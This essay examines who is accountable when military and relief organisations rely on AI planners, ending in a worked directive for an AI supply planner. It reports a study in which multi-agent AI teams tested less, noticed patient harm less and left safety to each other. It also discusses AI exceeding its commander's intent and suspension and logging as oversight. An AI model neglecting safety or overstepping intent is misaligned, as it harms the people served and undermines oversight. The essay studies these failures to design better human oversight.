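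This view has much in its favor. Someone always has to answer for the decision, and that person cannot blame the machine. It also gives commanders a reason to test an AI system and to refuse to use it when they do not trust it. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary on the June 2026 presidential memorandum, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes that experts from both parties have argued for this kind of human accountability for years. The memorandum's wording is fairly narrow, though. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for a list of obligations, which covers matters such as free speech, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance but not the quality of a plan for crossing a river.

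Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, and for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. The law sets no explicit limits on where commanders can use AI in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Legal experts told CNN that the speed of AI raises new questions about when and how often a human needs to take part.

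Pentagon policy also leaves these questions open. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but "appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive is also unclear about where AI agents that plan and propose courses of action fit. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

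Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, expects a growing need for legal experts at every stage from buying a weapon to firing it. So the law makes the commander accountable, but it is much less definite about how much checking the commander must do.

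War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* makes the main argument against treating AI as equipment. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision a person has already made, but AI in targeting makes the judgement itself, faster than anyone can question it. The nearest precedent is automated air defence, which can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance.

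General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, said that his command had built a system for attacking more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. One officer approving them all without sleep would have less than a minute and a half for each. In practice many people share the work, but critics at a hearing in Washington still warned that humans may not be able to check AI targeting fast enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

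The comparison with a truck is also weaker than it seems, because the commander is never the only person accountable, even with ordinary equipment. If the brakes fail, the mechanic has to explain why they failed, even though the commander has to answer for the journey.

### AI as staff

An AI system that drafts plans does a staff officer's work, so it might belong on the staff. According to American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), military planners consider AI agents mature enough to combine intelligence and model threats inside a headquarters, with a human still in the loop. Researchers often study a similar arrangement. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), the largest group of studies (34 percent) had one AI assisting one person in fixed roles, and only the person could make the final decision.

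Putting AI in the supporting role requires no change to doctrine, which already treats a staff recommendation as the commander's own decision once the commander adopts it. Commanders also have long experience questioning briefings and asking for second opinions.

But a human staff officer answers to the commander for the quality of the advice. Wilcox and Metcalf write that good staff officers "own" a problem because they know their recommendations affect soldiers' lives. In the game with the flawed plan, one player defended it even after the flaw came to light, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The player had handed responsibility for the plan to a machine that could not take it on.

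Wilcox and Metcalf want the person who briefs the plan to take responsibility for its consequences, and to stop using the AI whenever they no longer understand the plan. This makes a person accountable for the AI's advice, but it may also use up much of the time the AI saved, since an officer who receives a complete plan in under a minute may need an hour to understand it.

### AI as the visible end of an organisation

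The air commander's fighters depend on mechanics, weather forecasters and fuel crews. The AI's answer similarly depends on the engineers' office that keeps the bridge record, the supplier's programmers and the official who approved the system. On this view, the supporting side is the whole organisation, although the column's commander sees only the screen. This view matches the doctrine most closely because the organisation consists of people who can report a shortfall, explain a choice and face the consequences.

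The Pentagon is creating something similar for drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. An officer who needs drones might then have a supporting commander to ask. But the mission the Pentagon has approved concerns unmanned capabilities and does not mention AI that analyses or plans, so there would still be no supporting commander for systems such as Maven.

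But nobody commands the whole organisation. Its parts answer to different superiors, and the supplier is tied to it only by a contract. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a customer of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. Anthropic refused to drop the limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon, which demanded use for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

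Two commanders with such a disagreement would have taken it to their common superior. The Pentagon and Anthropic had no common superior, and they ended up in a legal battle. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This gives the government leverage over suppliers, but ending a contract would not provide support to a column that has to cross that night.

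The government's side of the organisation also has gaps. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach project teams the department's guidelines, had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO also recommended that the Pentagon define its AI oversight office's responsibilities more clearly.

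### AI as an agent with a role of its own

The most ambitious option is to give the AI a role of its own, like that of a subordinate or a supporting commander. Kolt (2026) analyses AI agents through agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, and identifies problems of information, discretion and loyalty. All three would arise at the river, where the planning system has data the commander has not seen, makes choices the commander did not specify, and may pursue something slightly different from what the commander wants. Officers have always had these problems with one another, and military organisations have rules for them. *Superintelligence and Law* goes further and treats AI agents as subjects of law in practice, because they make decisions and act with growing independence.

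Annett and Giordano make the same comparison when they call it "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system to exceed its commander's intent. The comparison fails when it comes to punishment. Armies punish insubordination because a soldier can understand an order, choose to disobey it and suffer for having done so, but switching off a program punishes nobody. Kolt also finds that the conventional solutions to agency problems have limits when the agent is an AI.

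Legislators could in theory make an AI system a legal person, as they have done with companies. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) examines practical reasons for doing so, such as making it easier to hold someone accountable, and reasons based on the AI's moral worth or autonomy. Chesterman finds neither kind sufficient yet. The practical reasons look especially weak in a headquarters. Unlike a company, which has money and directors, an AI system with legal personality but no assets could not pay anyone, and the people who built and used it could blame it when things went wrong.

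A smaller part of the idea is still useful. A commander can give an AI agent a defined task with limits and an end time, much as an establishing directive does for a supporting commander. People still have to answer for those limits and for what happens within them.

### Building command authority into software

Annett and Giordano (2026), both of the US National Defense University, reject the usual assurance that no machine can use lethal force without human approval in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an article for Breaking Defense. By the time a request for approval reaches a human, the AI may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, and approving every earlier step would be too slow. Their more technical proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), would therefore write the commander's intent and limits into the software in advance.

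Their mathematics resembles that of a filter in audio equipment. They treat the system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, A(f), where f stands for frequency. The slow components are matters that should hardly change during an operation, such as the commander's intent. The fast ones are reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each component can influence the system, and applying it to A(f) gives the behaviour that results, S(f). In an ordinary filter this would be a multiplication:

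S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

In the river example, the order to keep away from the village might have a weight of 1 and so keep its full force. Sudden changes of route might have a weight of 0.2, rising if the column comes under fire. The method is still incomplete. Annett and Giordano give no weights of their own, report no trials, and define S(f) as the system's behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in a caption.

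Under this scheme, much of the real authority belongs to whoever sets the weights. Annett and Giordano write that responsibility extends to the architecture that produces decisions, and that command authority includes configuring its constraints. This suggests the commander answers for the settings. But few commanders could turn "keep away from the village" into a weighting function. An engineer would write it, a tester would check it and an official would approve it, and the proposal does not specify which of them answers for a wrong weight.

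*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from software that gathers data and makes recommendations to systems that direct themselves. The river planner would be at the second level, where AI ranks options and shapes courses of action but the human is still the main authority. At the fourth level, people exercise authority mainly by designing and authorising the system, and responsibility can spread across everyone who worked on it. At the fifth, Annett and Giordano expect gaps in attribution, so investigators may be unable to connect an action to a person.

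Their remedies include compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, transparent outputs, and decision logs that auditors can examine. They insist that accountability stay with humans. With such logs, an investigator could probably find out who approved a step at a checkpoint, but not who was supposed to set the limits that led there, unless a named person had to sign for each limit.

### Duties with and without a holder

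The equipment view is right that the commander is accountable for the decision to cross. The staff view adds an officer who is accountable for the advice, and the organisational view adds people who are accountable for the data and the design. The agent view is useful for setting limits but doesn't identify anyone who can be held accountable. The table combines all four views for an AI planner at the river.

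| Duty | What the AI can do | Who can answer for it | Holder if nobody is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the intent | Turn a stated aim into plans | The column's commander for stating it, the analyst for entering it | The commander |
| Find out the need | Ask questions, if the design includes this | A staff officer acting as liaison | None |
| Choose the method | Select data and score options | The supplier for the design, the approving official for accepting it, the staff for the settings | Split, with nobody answering for the combination |
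| Report a shortfall | Display or send a warning | The data owner, the supplier and the analyst, each for what they know | None with a duty to tell the superior |
| Carry the risk | Estimate it | The column's commander for the mission and the drivers, the approving official for general use of the system | The commander, with no independent objector |
| Answer for the support | Supply records | An official who speaks for the whole supporting side | None |

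The places are all unfilled because nobody has been appointed to the supporting role. In the support relationship, a superior creates that role and appoints an officer to it, and the duties come with the appointment. An AI system is acquired through a purchase and a security approval, and neither step appoints anyone. The commander's accountability for the crossing does not fill the role, because the commander was supposed to receive the support.

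The superior who tells the column to rely on the AI is best placed to fill the post, as the establishing authority does between two commanders. The officer chosen would need to be able to call both the engineers' office and the supplier, and would have to tell the superior before nightfall if the bridge record is three weeks old.

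## Assigning duties before the work begins

A superior can write an establishing directive for work that depends on AI, much as they would for two commanders when one supports the other. The directive has to name a person or organisation for each duty that a supporting commander would otherwise hold.

In this invented example, a relief headquarters uses thirty trucks and one warehouse to supply twelve camps after a flood. Every night an AI system reads the stock counts, the number of people in each camp and the road reports. By 04:00 it drafts the day's supply plan, with a load, a route and a departure time for each truck. A duty officer approves the plan, and the first trucks leave at 06:00. The director of the headquarters is the establishing authority and writes the directive.

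### The task and its lead

The director starts by defining the task as a result, which is that every camp holds at least two days' food, water and medicine. "Run the AI supply planner" would be a worse definition, because the staff could run it perfectly while a camp went hungry. The director also ranks the aims that may conflict, with the drivers' safety first, then medicine, then food and water, and fuel costs last. If nobody ranks them, the software uses whatever ranking its supplier built in.

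The lead could be the duty officer or the head of supply. The duty officer sees each plan and knows what happened overnight, but works in shifts and cannot hire more trucks or stop using the software. The director therefore names the head of supply, who can do both, as lead. The head of supply lets the duty officers approve the daily plans but remains accountable for the deliveries.

### What the AI may supply

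The director can let the AI supply analysis, recommendations or a whole plan. If it supplies only analysis, the staff stay in practice but have to plan thirty truckloads overnight. A whole plan saves them that work but is harder to check. The director has the AI draft the whole plan for food and water, since the two-day reserve gives the staff time to correct a mistake. For medicine, the AI only reports stocks and needs, and a pharmacist decides what goes where.

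The director also has to choose whether to list what the AI may do or what it may not. A list of bans leaves the staff free to find new uses. But suppliers keep adding functions to their software, and a ban written in March may not cover a function added in May. Under a list of permitted uses, the new function stays off until someone has considered it. The director lists permitted uses, and sending instructions to drivers is not among them. The AI may route trucks only along roads that somebody has inspected within 48 hours. The list lapses after 60 days unless the director renews it.

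### Who vouches for the data, the model and its limits

Vouching for something means stating under one's own name that it is fit for use, and answering for that statement. The warehouse manager, the camp managers and the road engineer each vouch for their own figures, because they know far more about them than the data officer does. The director could instead ask the data officer to vouch for all the data, which would give the duty officer a single person to call at 04:00, but the data officer has never counted the sacks in the warehouse. The data officer therefore only has to confirm at 03:30 that all the figures have arrived and are recent.

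The supplier can vouch for the model it trained and delivered, but it may not know enough to vouch for how well the model works for a customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes such a case. Anthropic trained the Claude models that the Pentagon used, but it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivery. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests.

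The relief headquarters therefore needs a systems officer of its own. This officer runs the planner on last month's data, compares the drafts with what the camps actually needed, and repeats the test whenever the supplier replaces the model. The systems officer also keeps a one-page list of known limits, such as the planner reusing the previous day's headcount when a camp sends none. A duty officer who has read this will phone a camp that took in four busloads of people overnight but sent no headcount. The supplier should contribute to the list, but the director has no authority over the supplier, so the contract has to require it.

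### Suspension and shortfalls

The director allows anyone at the headquarters who holds a duty under the directive to suspend the planner, but only the head of supply may restart it. Suspending the planner unnecessarily for a day does much less harm than leaving a faulty one running, because staff can plan by hand with some trucks leaving late, while a faulty planner may cause a camp to run out of water. A narrower right to suspend would suit work in which a pause is itself dangerous, such as air defence. The right is of little use unless staff can still plan by hand, so the deputy head of supply runs a manual planning day every two weeks.

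The director can set thresholds for reporting shortfalls or rely on the staff's judgement. Thresholds prevent overnight arguments about what to report, so the directive requires staff to report any figure more than 24 hours old and any camp that the draft plan would leave with less than a day's stock. Because thresholds don't cover problems nobody foresaw, staff must also report anything else that makes them doubt the plan.

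Reports go first to the duty officer and the head of supply. If they cannot solve the problem with the trucks they have, the director has to hear of it by 05:00, while there is still time to borrow trucks or change the priorities. The data officer may call the director directly if the head of supply does not answer. Under the directive, the duty officer treats the data as out of date if the 03:30 confirmation does not arrive, because silence could mean either that all is well or that the data officer is asleep.

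### Decisions reserved for people

If the draft leaves the ninth camp without a truck, the duty officer may read thirty correct lines and not notice that a line is missing. The directive therefore reserves some decisions for a named person, who must make each one separately before the plan is complete.

The director reserves four decisions: leaving a camp out for the day, cutting a ration below the minimum, sending a driver down a road with a reported danger, and dividing a medicine that is too scarce for everyone who needs it. Each may cause permanent harm or depends on a value judgement that more data would not settle. A longer list would catch more mistakes, but an officer who has to sign forty decisions before 06:00 will probably sign them without much thought.

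General wording gives staff little guidance. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current systems, and AI initiating them in future systems while people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but an officer cannot tell from this phrase which decisions are critical. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but does not provide them.

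### Records

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes a continuous archive of how a military AI system functioned, the sequence of decisions, and what the operators entered. At the relief headquarters, that would mean saving the draft, the model version and settings, every warning, every change a person made, and the approver's name and the time of approval. The archive also needs a copy of the data as it stood when the AI drafted the plan, because the road engineer will have updated the road report several times before anyone investigates.

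The director asks for a one-line reason for each reserved decision, whether or not it follows the AI's analysis, so that following the AI is not the easier choice.

A complete archive can help people answer questions nobody anticipated, but camp records may identify displaced people, and a leak could endanger them. The director therefore keeps headcounts without names and deletes the files after two years unless an inquiry has begun. The head of supply and the supplier both have an interest in what the files show, so a compliance officer outside the supply team keeps a copy that neither can change.

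### The finished directive

| Duty | Named holder | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the aims, settle disputes, renew or end the arrangement | Ruth Pell, director | On request, and every sixty days |
| Keep two days' stock in every camp | Amadou Sy, head of supply | Always |
| Decide on omitted camps, reduced rations and dangerous roads | Amadou Sy | Before the plan is complete |
| Allocate medicine | Farida Aziz, pharmacist | Before the plan is complete |
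| Approve the day's plan | The duty officer, by name on the roster | By 05:45 |
| Vouch for stock figures | Tom Askew, warehouse manager | Every evening |
| Vouch for headcounts | Each camp manager, by name in an annex | Every evening |
| Vouch for road reports | Karin Holt, road engineer | At least every 48 hours |
| Confirm that all figures are in and recent | Luis Prado, data officer | 03:30 |
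| Test the planner and keep the list of limits | Li Wen, systems officer | At every change of model |
| Report faults discovered with other customers | Dana Lowe, the supplier's support manager, under the contract | Within 24 hours |
| Keep manual planning in practice | Owen Birch, deputy head of supply | Every two weeks |
| Keep the records | Mina Roth, compliance officer | Daily |

The table lists names as well as posts because a post can be vacant for weeks while everyone assumes someone holds it. Each holder also needs a deputy and has to hand over their duties in writing before leaving.

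### A duty with no holder

A directive that is complete when the director signs it can develop a gap later. Suppose a thirteenth camp opens and nobody adds its manager to the annex. The planner still needs a headcount, so someone enters an estimate of 400 people, which stays in place as the camp grows to 1,500. The director could find the gap with little effort by picking one line of the morning's plan and asking who vouched for each figure behind it. Otherwise, the gap comes to light when the camp runs out of food, and everyone involved can truthfully say they were not assigned the headcount.

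The same thing can happen inside the software, because some AI systems now consist of several agents that divide the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared such teams with a single agent doing the whole job. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and their program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

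The agents worked as a team of one project manager and eight programmers, each with one part of the program. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, and had to decide how far to favour safety. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating just 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models.

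The teams' programs generally caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Another AI model read the transcripts and looked for signs that the agents had left safety to one another. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. In the statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

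Srinivasan and colleagues then had the project manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The table gives the average change across all five models in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for the team | +12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification | +15 |
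| Single agent instead of a team | +24 |
| Safety lead | +26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | +32 |

Some failures don't show in the averages. The safety lead alone made no difference with Opus 4.1 and closed only about two thirds of the gap with Opus 4.7. On the second programming task, a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation, the safety lead alone gained 1.5 points, which could be chance. The lead with a specification gained 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. In a set of ten consulting assignments, an independent ethics lead raised the team's proposals above the single agent's ethics score, but the researchers report this for Opus 4.1, the oldest of the five models, which all come from one company.

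These results support both naming a lead and writing down what the lead has to protect. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and the researchers infer that it made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work. The extra safety also cost more money, because a program that catches more sepsis cases treats more patients. Somebody has to decide whether the safety is worth the money, which is why the director ranks the aims at the start. At the relief headquarters, the systems officer could ask the supplier to include a safety lead among the planner's agents. That agent might find more faults, but the systems officer would still be accountable for the tests.

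### A duty with two holders

Suppose the directive had told both the warehouse manager and the data officer to check the stock figures. If they both check and disagree, the duty officer receives two different numbers, and the mistake in the directive shows within a day. If each assumes the other has checked, the mistake can stay hidden for months. The records would reveal it sooner than a failure would, because they would show two people responsible for the check and no entry from either.

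Srinivasan and colleagues tried something similar by telling each of the eight programming agents that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the sepsis task, this did not reliably close the gap. Neither did having the agents review one another's work, even when told to look for safety problems. The result concerns software, but it is a reason to distrust a directive that makes safety "everyone's responsibility".

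The director can fix the defect by splitting the duty, so that the warehouse manager vouches that the count is right and the data officer confirms that it arrived on time. Unlike a duty, the power to suspend the planner can safely be shared, because any one holder can use it without waiting for the others.

### What existing rules require

The best-known American rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it does not apply to supply planning. It does not normally cover software that drafts plans for people to approve, although the boundary is less clear when the software's output goes straight to a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software linking the steps from detection to strike should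 itself count as a weapon system. That change would bring much targeting software under the directive, but not logistics software.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The June memorandum allowed 90 days for an update, until 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. An officer who relies on the 2023 text should first check for a replacement.

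Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 requires an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts to buy AI services. The clause stops suppliers from forbidding lawful uses, but it does not determine who in the military vouches for the data or who may suspend the system.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a directive because it divides duties between two parties. The provider, which is the supplier in the example, develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which is the relief headquarters, uses the system under its own authority. The Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

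| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Manage the quality of the data used to train and test the system | Make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Known limits | Explain accuracy and foreseeable risks in the instructions | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
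| Faults | Correct them, and report serious incidents to the authorities | Suspend use if the system may present a serious risk, and inform the provider and the authorities |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

A planner that only loads trucks is probably not high-risk. But the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential assistance, and systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services. If the headquarters extended its planner to either use, the duties in the table could apply. The director would still have to name a lead for the task, because the Act mostly places duties on organisations and does not require a deployer to name one.

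The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble adds that a military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for other purposes, such as humanitarian work. An army that lent its planner to the relief headquarters therefore could not rely on the exclusion for that use.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The headquarters' lawyers need to confirm the date now in force before anyone relies on a delay. The director can adopt the Act's logging rules in the meantime, although six months of logs may not be enough for an inquiry that starts late.

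### The supplier's say over use

A supplier may also want to limit what customers do with its model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in the autumn of 2025, during talks on deploying Claude more widely, when the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a company should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. In a memorandum, the Pentagon added that the company had asked for an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. In court, an under secretary traced this request to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get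 an exception for a prohibited use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department also feared a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives.

Anthropic based its argument on what it knew about the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company had no technical way to enforce its terms, and it offered to help move the work to another supplier.

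On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Within days, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. By September, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

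Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operational decisions beyond its usage terms, and noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

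On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company had no access to the model after delivery. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that under the majority's reasoning a logistics contractor who refuses to send staff into a war zone without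 protection might also count as a risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Meanwhile, the California ruling blocks one designation, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the other.

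A supplier can limit how the Pentagon uses its AI and still get contracts. OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Accountability depends greatly on when the supplier decides what its model may be used for. Commanders who know before an operation that a model is unavailable for some task can plan around the limit, as they would with an aircraft that cannot fly at night. If they have to phone the supplier during the operation, they share the decision with someone who is not accountable for the result. The Pentagon's worry is partly justified even when the limits are in writing, because people may disagree about whether a particular use is "autonomous", and someone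 has to interpret the word during the operation.

The relief headquarters can settle this in its contract. Suppose the supplier forbids customers to let the planner decide who is eligible for aid. The director adds eligibility to the reserved decisions, and the head of supply interprets the limit during operations. If the supplier disagrees with an interpretation, it cannot stop the trucks that morning, but it can object afterwards and end the contract with sixty days' notice.

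## Checking AI analysis and plans before approval

At the relief headquarters, the planner finishes its draft at 04:00 and the duty officer has to approve it by 05:45. That leaves 105 minutes for thirty trucks, or three and a half minutes per truck. The officer's signature doesn't show whether they studied the draft or just scrolled to the bottom. For approval to be more than a signature, the officer has to check the sources and their dates, check whether the conclusion follows from them, look for options the AI left out, and know when to refuse.

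### Testing the sources

Suppose the draft sends four trucks to the seventh camp along the valley road. The officer opens the road report that this assignment relies on and checks who vouched for it and when somebody last saw the road. The date of entry can mislead, because a clerk may have typed in yesterday what an engineer saw last week. Agreement between sources can also mislead, because a headcount will match the planner's forecast if a busy camp manager copied the forecast instead of counting.

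The officer also has to read the source, because a citation makes an answer persuasive even when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. These results depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the AI's answer.

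| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the AI's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The most worrying figure comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers also did not assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The sources were useful overall, as the AI was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting source and on 65.8 percent of the others. The duty officer can reasonably trust a line more when it has a source, but still needs to check whether the report covers this road this week and whether anything in it counts against the plan.

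### Testing the inference

Correct figures can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the fourth camp used half as much water this week, and the planner halves its delivery. The stock count is accurate, but consumption fell because the camp's pump broke and families are drinking from the river. The officer has to ask what else could explain the figures and find the easiest way to check, which here is a phone call to the camp. The officer can also quickly test the planner by changing an input. If the officer raises a headcount from 400 to 1,500 and the load stays the same, the planner isn't using the headcount.

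Some conclusions also depend on a value judgement. In targeting, a commander must weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that an AI estimate of casualties can become an anchor, a first number from which people adjust too little even when new information suggests a different one. Dorsey sees the same danger in the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a threshold that several armed forces have used. If expected civilian deaths fall below it, a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. A low estimate therefore affects who may approve the strike, but the commander still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

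### Looking for missing options

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who rely on automation both act on its wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. An option the AI left out is one of these unflagged problems, and it is hard to notice because nothing on the screen is false.

The simplest way to catch omissions is to check the AI's draft against a list that did not come from the AI. The duty officer can compare the draft with the roster of twelve camps. The commander of the supply column can count nine crossings on a paper map before opening the screen, then ask why the system shows only three. The option of waiting is also easy to miss, because a program asked for routes will produce routes. If the road engineer reports again at 07:00, holding two trucks for an hour may be better than either route in the draft.

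### Knowing when to refuse

The duty officer should refuse a line if nobody can trace a figure on which someone's safety depends, if a source is older than the directive allows, or if a reserved decision has no signature. The officer should also refuse if there is too little time to check the line and a mistake would be serious. It helps to set these limits in advance, because at 05:40, with thirty trucks idling, signing is much easier than refusing. The officer can also refuse part of a plan, for example by holding two trucks and releasing the other twenty-eight.

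But rejecting correct advice can be just as harmful. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. An officer who rejects an AI's advice therefore needs a reason and a workable alternative, such as a plan made by hand.

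### How checking a plan differs from checking a finding

An engineer can check a single finding, such as "the north bridge will bear the trucks," by inspecting the bridge. A plan has many parts, and small error rates add up. If each of thirty truck assignments independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all thirty are right is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent, so roughly one plan in four would contain a mistake.

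Parts of a plan that are each correct can also conflict. Two trucks may each have a sensible departure time but need the same loading bay at 05:55. Thirty trucks form 435 pairs, too many to compare one by one, so the officer should check what the trucks share, such as the loading bays, the fuel pump, the drivers and the narrow bridge. Finally, a plan with no mistakes can still be designed for the wrong aim, such as saving fuel when the director put fuel last.

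*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make people examine an AI's plan. The 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, even though it reduced overreliance less than asking about assumptions did.

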